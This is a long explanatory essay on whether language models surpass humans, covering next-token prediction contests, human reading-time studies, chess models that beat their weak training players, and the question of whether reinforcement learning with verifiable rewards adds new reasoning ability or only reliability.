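One objection to these contests is that the models have read far more than the people. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by age 12, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025). Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A person might well predict better than a model that had learned from the same 100 million words.

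Shlegeris and colleagues wanted to know how well existing models perform the task they train on. The models' far greater amount of practice would be a decisive objection if the question were who learns more efficiently, since people still seem to have a large advantage there. The researchers treat the models' broad knowledge as part of the reason for the result, because predicting web text sometimes takes more knowledge than a person could remember. AlphaZero also played better chess than people after far more practice than any person has had.

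A bigger problem with calling the models superhuman is that the human players had little training. The most experienced players in the token game had practised for about five hours and weren't selected for talent, whereas Go professionals have practised since childhood and beaten many others to reach the top. The results show that small models beat ordinary educated people, but not that they are superhuman in the strict sense. Shlegeris and colleagues think that with enough practice some people might beat models like GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones. That seems plausible given the 27-point gap between the players and GPT-3, but nobody has tested it with highly trained players.

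Another possibility is that people predict better than they can report, because much of the prediction involved in reading and listening is unconscious. Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity in nine people with epilepsy as they listened to the podcast without being told to predict, and found information about the next word up to 800 milliseconds before it began. This shows that the brain predicts words spontaneously, but not how accurate its predictions are compared with a model's.

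### What reading times reveal

Researchers can study people's unconscious predictions indirectly, through reading times. People read predictable words faster, so the time they spend on a word depends partly on how much they expected it. Researchers track readers' eye movements or have them press a key to reveal each word, then test how well a model's probabilities explain the times. The readers do not need to guess words, understand tokens or state probabilities.

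For years, models that predicted text more accurately also explained reading times better. Oh and Linzen write that this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onwards. More powerful models assigned high probabilities to words that readers had evidently not expected. Shain and colleagues, in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024), found that GPT-2 small explained reading times better than larger models such as GPT-J and GPT-3. It also did better than simpler models, which look only at the last few words or rely on grammatical rules.

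Oh and Linzen argue that current models predict too well to imitate human readers. One of the two main reasons they give is the models' long-term memory. Given the words "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers never knew or have forgotten where he was born. In an analysis of reading times, models underestimated how unexpected such names were to people, and larger models did so more. Models trained on less text fit human reading times better, as one would expect if excess knowledge were the problem.

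The other reason is short-term memory. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can look up any earlier word in its context window, which may hold thousands or millions of words. If a story mentions onions on a shopping list and returns to the list several pages later, the model can retrieve the exact word. When a passage repeats earlier text, models can assign each repeated word a probability close to 1. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered the text word for word.

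Good memory may also explain why models handle some confusing sentences more easily than people do. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "man" as a noun and have to start again when they realise it is a verb. The probabilities of standard language models predict only a slight delay at such points, possibly because the models can keep several interpretations available at once. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes that models of different sizes and architectures underestimate the delay.

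Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their memory explanation as preliminary because much of it is correlational, and they call for new experiments that test people's knowledge and memory directly. Reading times also depend on more than prediction, since a reader may pause over a sentence that is hard to interpret even if the next word was expected. The reading studies and the guessing games have different weaknesses, but both indicate that large models predict text better than ordinary readers do.

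### Comparisons with newer models

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo are long obsolete. Language models have since become better at prediction, which probably makes the main conclusion safer but also makes the available contests a poor guide to the size of the gap today. Recent studies have mostly examined how closely models resemble people, rather than which of the two predicts a given text more accurately.

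*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares the words people chose to continue unfinished sentences with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 that differ in size but were trained on the same text. It uses 3,085 sentences, each of which at least 100 people had continued with one word. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp".

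Larger models matched people's answers better, but when three out of four people gave the same word, even the best-fitting model typically gave it a probability of only about 25%. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) also found a strong overall correlation between models and people on these sentences, with larger disagreements about unlikely words.

These sentences have no correct ending, so the studies measure agreement with people rather than accuracy. A model's predictions can differ from people's and still be more accurate on real text, just as AlphaGo Zero could choose different moves from professionals and still play better.

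Larger models match people's guesses at the next word better than smaller models do, but match their reading times worse. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that this is because the two tasks depend on different things. When people complete a sentence, they look for a word that fits its meaning, and larger models are good at this. Recognising a word while reading also depends on how often it appears next to the words before it, and larger models are less sensitive to these simple patterns.

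Human answers are also a crude measure of what people expect. If one person in a thousand would give a certain word, a sample of 100 people has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the word then looks no more likely than one nobody would use. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) finds that this imprecision is one reason model probabilities explain reading effort better than human answers do. Models also distinguish between words with similar meanings and give more accurate probabilities to rare words. A contest between people and current models would have to overcome the same problem, because real text contains many words that few people would guess.

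### Why GPT-2 could predict better and write worse

GPT-2 was better than most people at predicting text but worse at writing it. Its sentences were usually grammatical, but longer passages drifted off the subject or contradicted themselves. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that the two tasks require different abilities. Writing coherently requires only one reasonable continuation at each point. To predict well, a model has to estimate the probability of every plausible continuation, using any clue that helps, including details that don't affect coherence, such as whether an author prefers "but" or "however".

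Averaging also hides the mistakes that readers care about most. Suppose a model does half a bit better than a person on each of 999 tokens of a story, but 20 bits worse on one other token because it missed that a character died in the first chapter. The model is still about 480 bits ahead overall. A reader would hardly notice the 999 small advantages, but would notice if the dead character spoke.

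When a model writes, its mistakes also become part of the text it has to continue. In a prediction test, the model always receives the real text so far, so an error at one position does not affect the next. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being a serious mistake, a 200-token passage would contain at least one about 87% of the time.

A model can beat people at predicting the next token even when readers can tell its text from a person's, as GPT-2 did. Someone who mainly cares about writing might therefore prefer to test whether readers can tell the difference. That is a reasonable test of writing, and it is close to what Shen and colleagues measured in 2017.

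Perplexity is a useful guide to the relative abilities of language models. GPT-3 predicted text better than GPT-2 and was also much better at writing and many other tasks. Perplexity is a poor guide when comparing models with people, because a person can write and reason well but be bad at assigning probabilities to other people's words. A model that beats humans at prediction may therefore be far below them in general ability, and the point at which models overtook people in perplexity has no special significance for other tasks.

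Judging a model only by what it writes can underestimate what it has learned. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that even a small model that writes poorly may contain information about text that researchers studying its internal workings do not have, which could make those workings harder to understand.

The experiments support Vaniver's example from the LessWrong exchange if "superhuman" means better than ordinary people. For larger models, they probably also support it in the strict sense. The models became this good without recursive self-improvement. But GPT-2 is very good at predicting human writing without being intelligent in most of the ways the writers were. Next-token prediction may therefore not be close enough to intelligence to produce the superhuman intelligence Vaniver thought possible.

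## Whether a model trained on human work can exceed the people who produced it

Language models predict text better than ordinary people, but most people use them to write, answer questions and solve problems. According to a common argument, a model trained to imitate people can't do these things better than the people it imitates. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) notes that AI caught up with people on many tests largely by learning to predict what people would do, and asks whether learning this way limits AI to human-level performance.

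The argument for a ceiling is that training rewards a base model for predicting what the author wrote, whether or not the author was right. If 60% of the players in the training data blunder in a certain chess position, the model's average loss there is lowest when it gives the blunders a total probability of 60%. A model that gave the best move a probability above 40% would play better chess but have a higher loss.

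### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. An author can choose 83 and 97, multiply them, and write "8,051, 83, 97". A model that has seen only "8,051" must factor the number to predict the rest. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can multiply them almost instantly, but no known method lets today's computers factor the product in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to do this either, but uses the example to show that an author's ability doesn't limit how hard the text is to predict.

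Authors also write down things they did not have to work out. A scientist runs an experiment and reports the result, but a model that has read only the methods section has to predict it. Likewise, people make mistakes without having to work them out, but the model has to predict them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play the part with all the right errors, without being prone to those errors herself.

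Eli, a forum commenter, quotes an earlier version of the argument: it would be easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one that imitates his play well enough to fool a scholar, because there are many ways to play as well as he did but only one way to play exactly like him.

Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted that prediction has no ceiling at the human level, but doubted that much follows from this about real models. One wrote that we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its loss function would ideally reward. The same commenter pointed out that human brains also predict, for example, incoming signals from the retina. Doing this perfectly would require understanding nearly everything in the observable universe, but brains manage with a rough approximation. Another saw no reason to think that current architectures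 could ever predict that well with a realistic model size and amount of training text.

Yudkowsky answered that he was only rejecting the claim that a model trained on human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. He is right, because better prediction lowers the loss even when the model already predicts better than any person. The commenters are right that only experiments can show how capable a particular model becomes.

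The argument also doesn't show that skill at predicting people's work becomes skill at doing it. A model that perfectly predicted the moves of weak chess players would predict their blunders too, and if people used it to play chess by imitating those players, it would blunder just as often. A model must do something other than imitate its sources exactly if it is to outperform them.

### How the most common answer can beat every individual

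Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this is possible. In their terms, a model transcends its sources if its average score on a task is higher than that of the best individual who produced its training data. Suppose *k* people contribute equally to the data, and person *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training leads the model to the average of these probabilities:

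*f*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*).

If a model imitates people faithfully, choosing each answer as often as they do, its expected score is the average of their scores. That average can't be higher than the best person's score, so the ceiling argument is correct for such a model.

The program that runs a model can adjust the model's probabilities for possible answers before it picks one. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour answers that were already likely, and close to 0 the program almost always picks the most likely one.

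Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and plays each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that learns these percentages also picks the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and each mistake has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, so the model picks the best move 0.16/0.22, or about 73%, of the time. Near a temperature of 0, the model almost always picks the best move, although no player in the data finds it more than 40% of the time.

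Now suppose 40% of players still find the best move, but 55% fall for the same tempting capture and 5% play something else. Lowering the temperature then makes the model worse.

| Temperature | Best move chosen when mistakes differ | Best move chosen when most players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 22% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a vote among the people in the data. A vote removes mistakes that differ from person to person but reinforces those that most people share. Low-temperature sampling can also improve on a single person. If a player usually finds the best move and otherwise moves at random, a model trained only on that player's games can beat the player by always choosing the most frequent move.

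### Chess models trained only on weak players

To test this on real data, Zhang and colleagues used games from Lichess, a free chess website whose database for January to October 2023 contains about a billion games. They trained three models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The ratings use Glicko-2, a system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

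Each model was a transformer with 50 million weights, trained to predict the next character in chess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The text included the moves and result of each game, but not the board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, which they had rated at about 1,550, 1,840 and 2,140 on the Lichess scale. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

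At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues put the first model closer to 1,450. That 450-point lead would still mean scoring about 93% against the strongest players in its training data. Both models surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

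Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the 1,000-limit model, the researchers compared each move with 100 alternatives the model might have chosen at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. At the low temperature, the model matched Stockfish's first choice on 30% of moves, up from 23%. Its chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote avoids most of those blunders.

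Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1,500 model failed because its training data was less varied. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, on a scale from 0, when everyone makes the same move, to 1, when every legal move is equally popular. Variety fell as the rating limit rose. They think a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 is more than random mistakes, because the better player understands things that voting among weaker players can't supply.

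The evidence for this explanation is limited. Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames. Another possible explanation is that about 1,500 is close to the best a network of this size can do without the board position as input, since two models reached that level and the third did not exceed it. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

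A simpler simulation gives more direct evidence that variety matters. Five artificial experts each sorted data points into ten classes using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. That experiment supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors, but it doesn't show that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training data, because it didn't compare the two.

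### Drawing on specialists

Voting can also combine the skills of people who are good at different things. For example, ten players might each play perfectly in a different one of ten equally common types of position and choose at random among 20 legal moves in the rest. Each would find the best move 14.5% of the time overall. When their move probabilities are averaged, the best move in any position gets 14.5% and every other move gets 4.5%, so a model that always picks the most likely move would play perfectly.

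This works because the non-specialists make random mistakes, but in practice people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish skill denoising, which removes random errors, from skill selection, in which the model relies on the people who know the subject. Skill selection works only if experts write more about what they know than about what they don't.

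Suppose 900 of 1,000 people believe a myth about contract law and the other 100 are lawyers who know better. If everyone writes one sentence on the subject, 90% of the sentences repeat the myth. If each lawyer writes 20 sentences and everyone else still writes one, there are 2,000 correct sentences and 900 wrong ones, so the most common answer is now the right one, and a model can learn it without being told who the lawyers are.

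With just two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both, without any help from low temperatures, only if

E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*ᵦ(*x*)) (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0.

Here *r* is an expert's average score on question *x*, *g* is the share of the writing on that question that comes from the expert, and E is the average over the test questions. Roughly, whoever knows more about a question must tend to write more about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each produces 90% of the writing in their own field, a model that reproduces their answers in those proportions scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%. Zhang and colleagues' proof that faithful imitation can't beat the best source doesn't apply here, because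 it assumes that everyone contributes equally to every question.

Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas with facts about fictional people, places and occupations, which no language model could have learned earlier. They simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs, and trained GPT-2 on paragraphs these experts wrote. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it did only about as well as a single expert. A vote among experts who are each right 20% of the time can still select the correct answer when their wrong answers are spread over many alternatives.

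For the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 small subjects, and each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the total. They also varied how closely experts kept to their own subjects. In the strictest version, an expert who was right about 30% of the facts in a subject wrote down only 30% of them. With enough experts, the model got nearly every answer right, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew.

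### Combining facts that no one person knew

In both of those tests, at least some experts knew the answers. Abreu and colleagues' third category, skill generalisation, covers questions that none of the experts can answer alone. Suppose one expert knows that Ana was born in Belmora and another knows that Belmora's mayor is Teo. Neither can name the mayor of Ana's birthplace, but a model that has learned both facts might.

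For this harder test, the researchers used a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. They trained it on six million paragraphs of single facts, along with up to 80,000 two-step facts that some individual expert knew, so it could learn how such questions work. With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% of the questions that no expert could, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. Training on the single facts in more varied wording raised the model's score to 37%.

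These scores are low given that the model could recall almost every individual fact. It answered over 60% of the questions when it was allowed to write out the intermediate step, such as the name of Ana's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues point out that this makes the task easier. Once the model has written "Belmora", an expert in the training data could answer the remaining question, so the problem becomes one of selection.

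The model in this experiment therefore answered questions that no single source could have answered, but the answers followed directly from what the sources had written. A person who read all the paragraphs and took notes could have found the same answers. The categories leave out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery. Their controlled experiments also did not test whether models trained on real text exceed their sources in the same ways.

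### A chess model that learned from a stronger program

A much stronger chess model can look like better evidence against the ceiling. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights on positions from 10 million Lichess games. The model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the site, far above most of the players whose games supplied the positions.

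The model learned from the chess engine Stockfish 16, not from those players. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish spent up to 50 milliseconds searching ahead and estimated the chance of winning, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. Run one at a time, these searches would have taken about 24 years. The transformer learned to predict the estimates, and then played without searching ahead by choosing the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

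The fair comparison is therefore with Stockfish, and the model did not surpass it.

| | Rating against other programs on Lichess | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, the teacher | 2,713 | 99.8% |

A 414-point deficit corresponds to an expected score of about 8% against the teacher. The rating of 2,895 can't be compared with Stockfish's 2,713, because the first comes from games against people and the second from games against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the large gap between the transformer's own two ratings: the two groups of opponents rarely play each other, programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and people tend to resign in hopeless positions while programs play on.

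Playing on matters because the transformer was bad at finishing won games. When several moves all seemed certain to win, it could switch from one plan to another without making progress. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the transformer's top moves when the game was almost certainly won, so Stockfish's search still had a small role in play.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to approximate the results of a search well enough to play strongly without searching. Almost all the puzzle positions were new to it, so it was not relying on memory. Ruoss and colleagues nevertheless consider this kind of training unlikely to produce a model much better than its teacher. The model here had only one teacher and could not fully reproduce that teacher's evaluations.

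AlphaGo Zero's network also learned by copying a stronger player, its own search, but the search improved as the network did. Ruoss and colleagues trained their model on Stockfish's estimates, which stayed the same throughout training.

### How far above its sources

Models trained only to imitate human chess players rated up to 1,000 played about 450 to 500 rating points above that limit, the largest gain in the human data. The gain shrank to about 200 points with a limit of 1,300 and disappeared at 1,500. None of these models came near the best human players, so even those that surpassed their sources were not superhuman in the strict sense.

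Abreu and colleagues' models beat their sources by far more, scoring nearly perfectly after training on experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts. But this compares the models with individual experts, who together knew almost everything the models did. A committee that voted on every move or passed each question to the right specialist might have done as well, just as the pooled guesses of 50 people matched GPT-2 at predicting the words of a podcast. A language model makes such pooling fast and cheap, which can be very useful even if it adds no new knowledge. A model that has learned from specialists in cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky may be able to discuss all three expertly, which few if any people can.

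It is much harder to surpass the best people at what they do best. They make fewer random mistakes that a vote could remove, and their remaining mistakes may come from something nobody in the field understands. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find new solutions that human experts could not. Yudkowsky's argument does allow for that possibility, since accurate prediction might require a model to discover things its sources did not know.

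The limits of pure imitation matter less for current systems than for earlier ones. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said the question was academic by 2024, because developers were already adding synthetic data, human feedback and other training techniques. A model rewarded for correct answers during training can also learn from a solution that no person in its data would have written.

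## Training language models on problems with checkable answers

Imitation rewards a model for matching its sources, whereas reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. A model trained on human text can already produce plausible attempts at a mathematics problem. If a program can check the answers, training can favour whatever led to the correct ones. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, combines a language model's broad knowledge with the kind of feedback that AlphaGo Zero got from winning and losing.

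### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

Developers often train a base model on worked solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

Each training step used 32 questions from areas such as mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each, following a short template in which its reasoning came before its answer. A program compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran code against a set of tests. The model also received a reward for using the required format, but its reasoning was not graded.

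The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* earned reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage was

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The algorithm also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek updated every 400 steps.

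Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's, which is a lower standard than the best competitors' scores.

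The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. Nobody had shown it examples of this during reinforcement learning, although its original training text may have contained some. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek intervened by doubling the maximum length of an attempt, and both accuracy and solution length jumped.

### AlphaProof and formal proofs

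Marking only the final answer gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning. A proof checker avoids this by verifying every step. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to check it this way.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, learned to write proofs in Lean with a method modelled on AlphaZero. It treats what remains to be proved as the board position and each proof step as a move. A network suggests promising steps, a search explores where they lead, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The network then trains on the proofs the search finds, much as in expert iteration.

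Training AlphaProof required far more problems than mathematicians had written in Lean, so a language model translated about one million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. The statements did not need to come with proofs, because AlphaProof had to find those itself. A translation that changed a problem's meaning could still be useful practice, because Lean could check a proof of the resulting statement.

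For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem and trained on them before trying the original again. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) equates to a silver medal. AlphaProof's developers acknowledge that it has limits on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025).

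### Counting success over many attempts

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether such training creates new ability. A model's accuracy might rise from 15.6% to 77.9% because it learned to solve problems it could not before, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally.

To distinguish these, researchers let a model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. They call the share of problems solved within *k* attempts pass@*k*. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

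1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail if it gets one try. If it gets 256 tries, the chance that they all fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once.

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem, but lower its score when it gets many. In the following example, training makes the model much better at one problem and nearly eliminates its rare successes on another.

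| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

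Almost all the problems that the trained models solved were ones the original models could also solve. The original models also assigned a high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could have produced those solutions without the training. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than it had before that training, however many attempts each version was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

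Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, since a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by chance. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took a set of school mathematics questions and read the solutions to the hardest ones the models solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, with valid reasoning in at least one solution for 24 of them. The programming results were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

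The narrowing happens partly because training cannot reward a success that never occurs. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all 16 attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewards from such a group don't change the model's weights. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer.

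### Does it matter that the ability was already there?

If nobody can tell which answer is right, a model that succeeds in one of 256 attempts is much less useful than one that succeeds in most of them. But when a proof checker or a set of tests can pick out the correct answer, making many attempts is a practical way to solve hard problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that losing rare successes therefore makes a model less useful for systems that search through many solutions, even if its first answers improve.

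Whether an ability was "already there" also depends on how many attempts one allows. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually have played a superhuman game by chance, but that doesn't mean it already knew how to play Go. Yue and colleagues make a similar point about choosing tokens at random, and stress that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts. Their result shows that the starting model matters far more for language models than it did for AlphaGo Zero, but doesn't rule out reinforcement learning going beyond the starting model. They leave open whether much more training would change the result.

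### ProRL and the effect of longer training

Researchers at the chip company Nvidia tested that possibility by training a small model for much longer, using a method called ProRL. The method regularly resets the reference copy and uses other measures to keep the model from settling too early on a few kinds of solution. They reported that the longer training let the model solve problems its starting model could not.

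Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the released ProRL models with up to thousands of attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved. On a few kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead over its starting model however many attempts the researchers allowed. These results are some evidence of new ability, although the second version lost far more questions than it gained.

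The same tests show how valuable reliability can be. On another set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. Both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts, so comparing the models only on that measure would miss the improvement from training.

### Later evidence that training can add ability

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fall in pass@256 can conceal real gains. The study tracked individual problems while training a model with seven billion weights. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others became unsolvable within 256 attempts. Longer training mostly added to the problems lost. On two difficult benchmarks, going from 5 to 20 passes through the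 training problems raised average accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to training too much on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the model would very likely solve it within 256 attempts, so more training on it cannot raise pass@256 noticeably. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Their version of the algorithm could learn from these problems because it penalised wrong attempts without comparing them with the rest of the group.

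The method built on this idea produced uneven gains. On three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 0.4 percentage points or less. On the 2025 AIME it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. It is also hard to establish that a model could not have solved a problem before training. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so some apparent discoveries may be luck.

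Cai and colleagues report larger gains with outside help. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems that a model rarely or never solved, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the new ideas may have come from the teacher, so these gains are weaker evidence that a model can find such ideas alone.

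### Problems slightly beyond the model's reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided much of this uncertainty by controlling everything a model had learned. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths.

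More practice on problems with 7 to 10 operations improved accuracy but not pass@128. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, also improved pass@128 on problems with up to 20 operations. This gain disappeared when the practice problems were much too hard. Zhang and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement, because many experiments that found no new ability used standard mathematics and programming tasks that the starting models were already good at.

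When a solution requires many steps to go right, a model can become able to solve new problems by getting more reliable at steps it already knows. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, its chance of completing a 50-step solution is about 1 in 70,000, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 98%, the chance rises to 36%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives this explanation for new abilities that appear during reinforcement learning.

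Finding an entirely new approach seems to be harder. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model to solve artificial arithmetic puzzles in two ways, by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each suited a different type of puzzle, and at first the model chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy on harder puzzles rose to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method did not invent the other, and their accuracy levelled off at about 50% or 60%.

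Results on combining known skills are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and almost always failed when it required a new strategy. But training on combinations can help. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights on pairs of linked problems, then tested it on chains of three. The model scored 74%, compared with 46% for the same model trained on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained to combine numbers into a target could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as new arrangements of operations.

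A broader test of released models still suggests that training mainly improves reliability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models with the ones they were trained from. Much of the apparent gain under tight length limits came from finishing answers within the limit. On problems where training had helped under a limit of 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the original models 44%, but the originals reached 80% when they had 64,000 tokens. Problems that an original model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain on any of four test sets.

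Most of the measured improvement in these studies therefore came from making the models' existing abilities more reliable, and less came from enabling them to solve new problems. The largest model in any of the studies had 32 billion weights, and many were far smaller, so the results are a poor guide to what the largest training runs can achieve, especially if those runs keep supplying problems slightly harder than the model can already solve.

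### Absolute Zero and models that set their own problems

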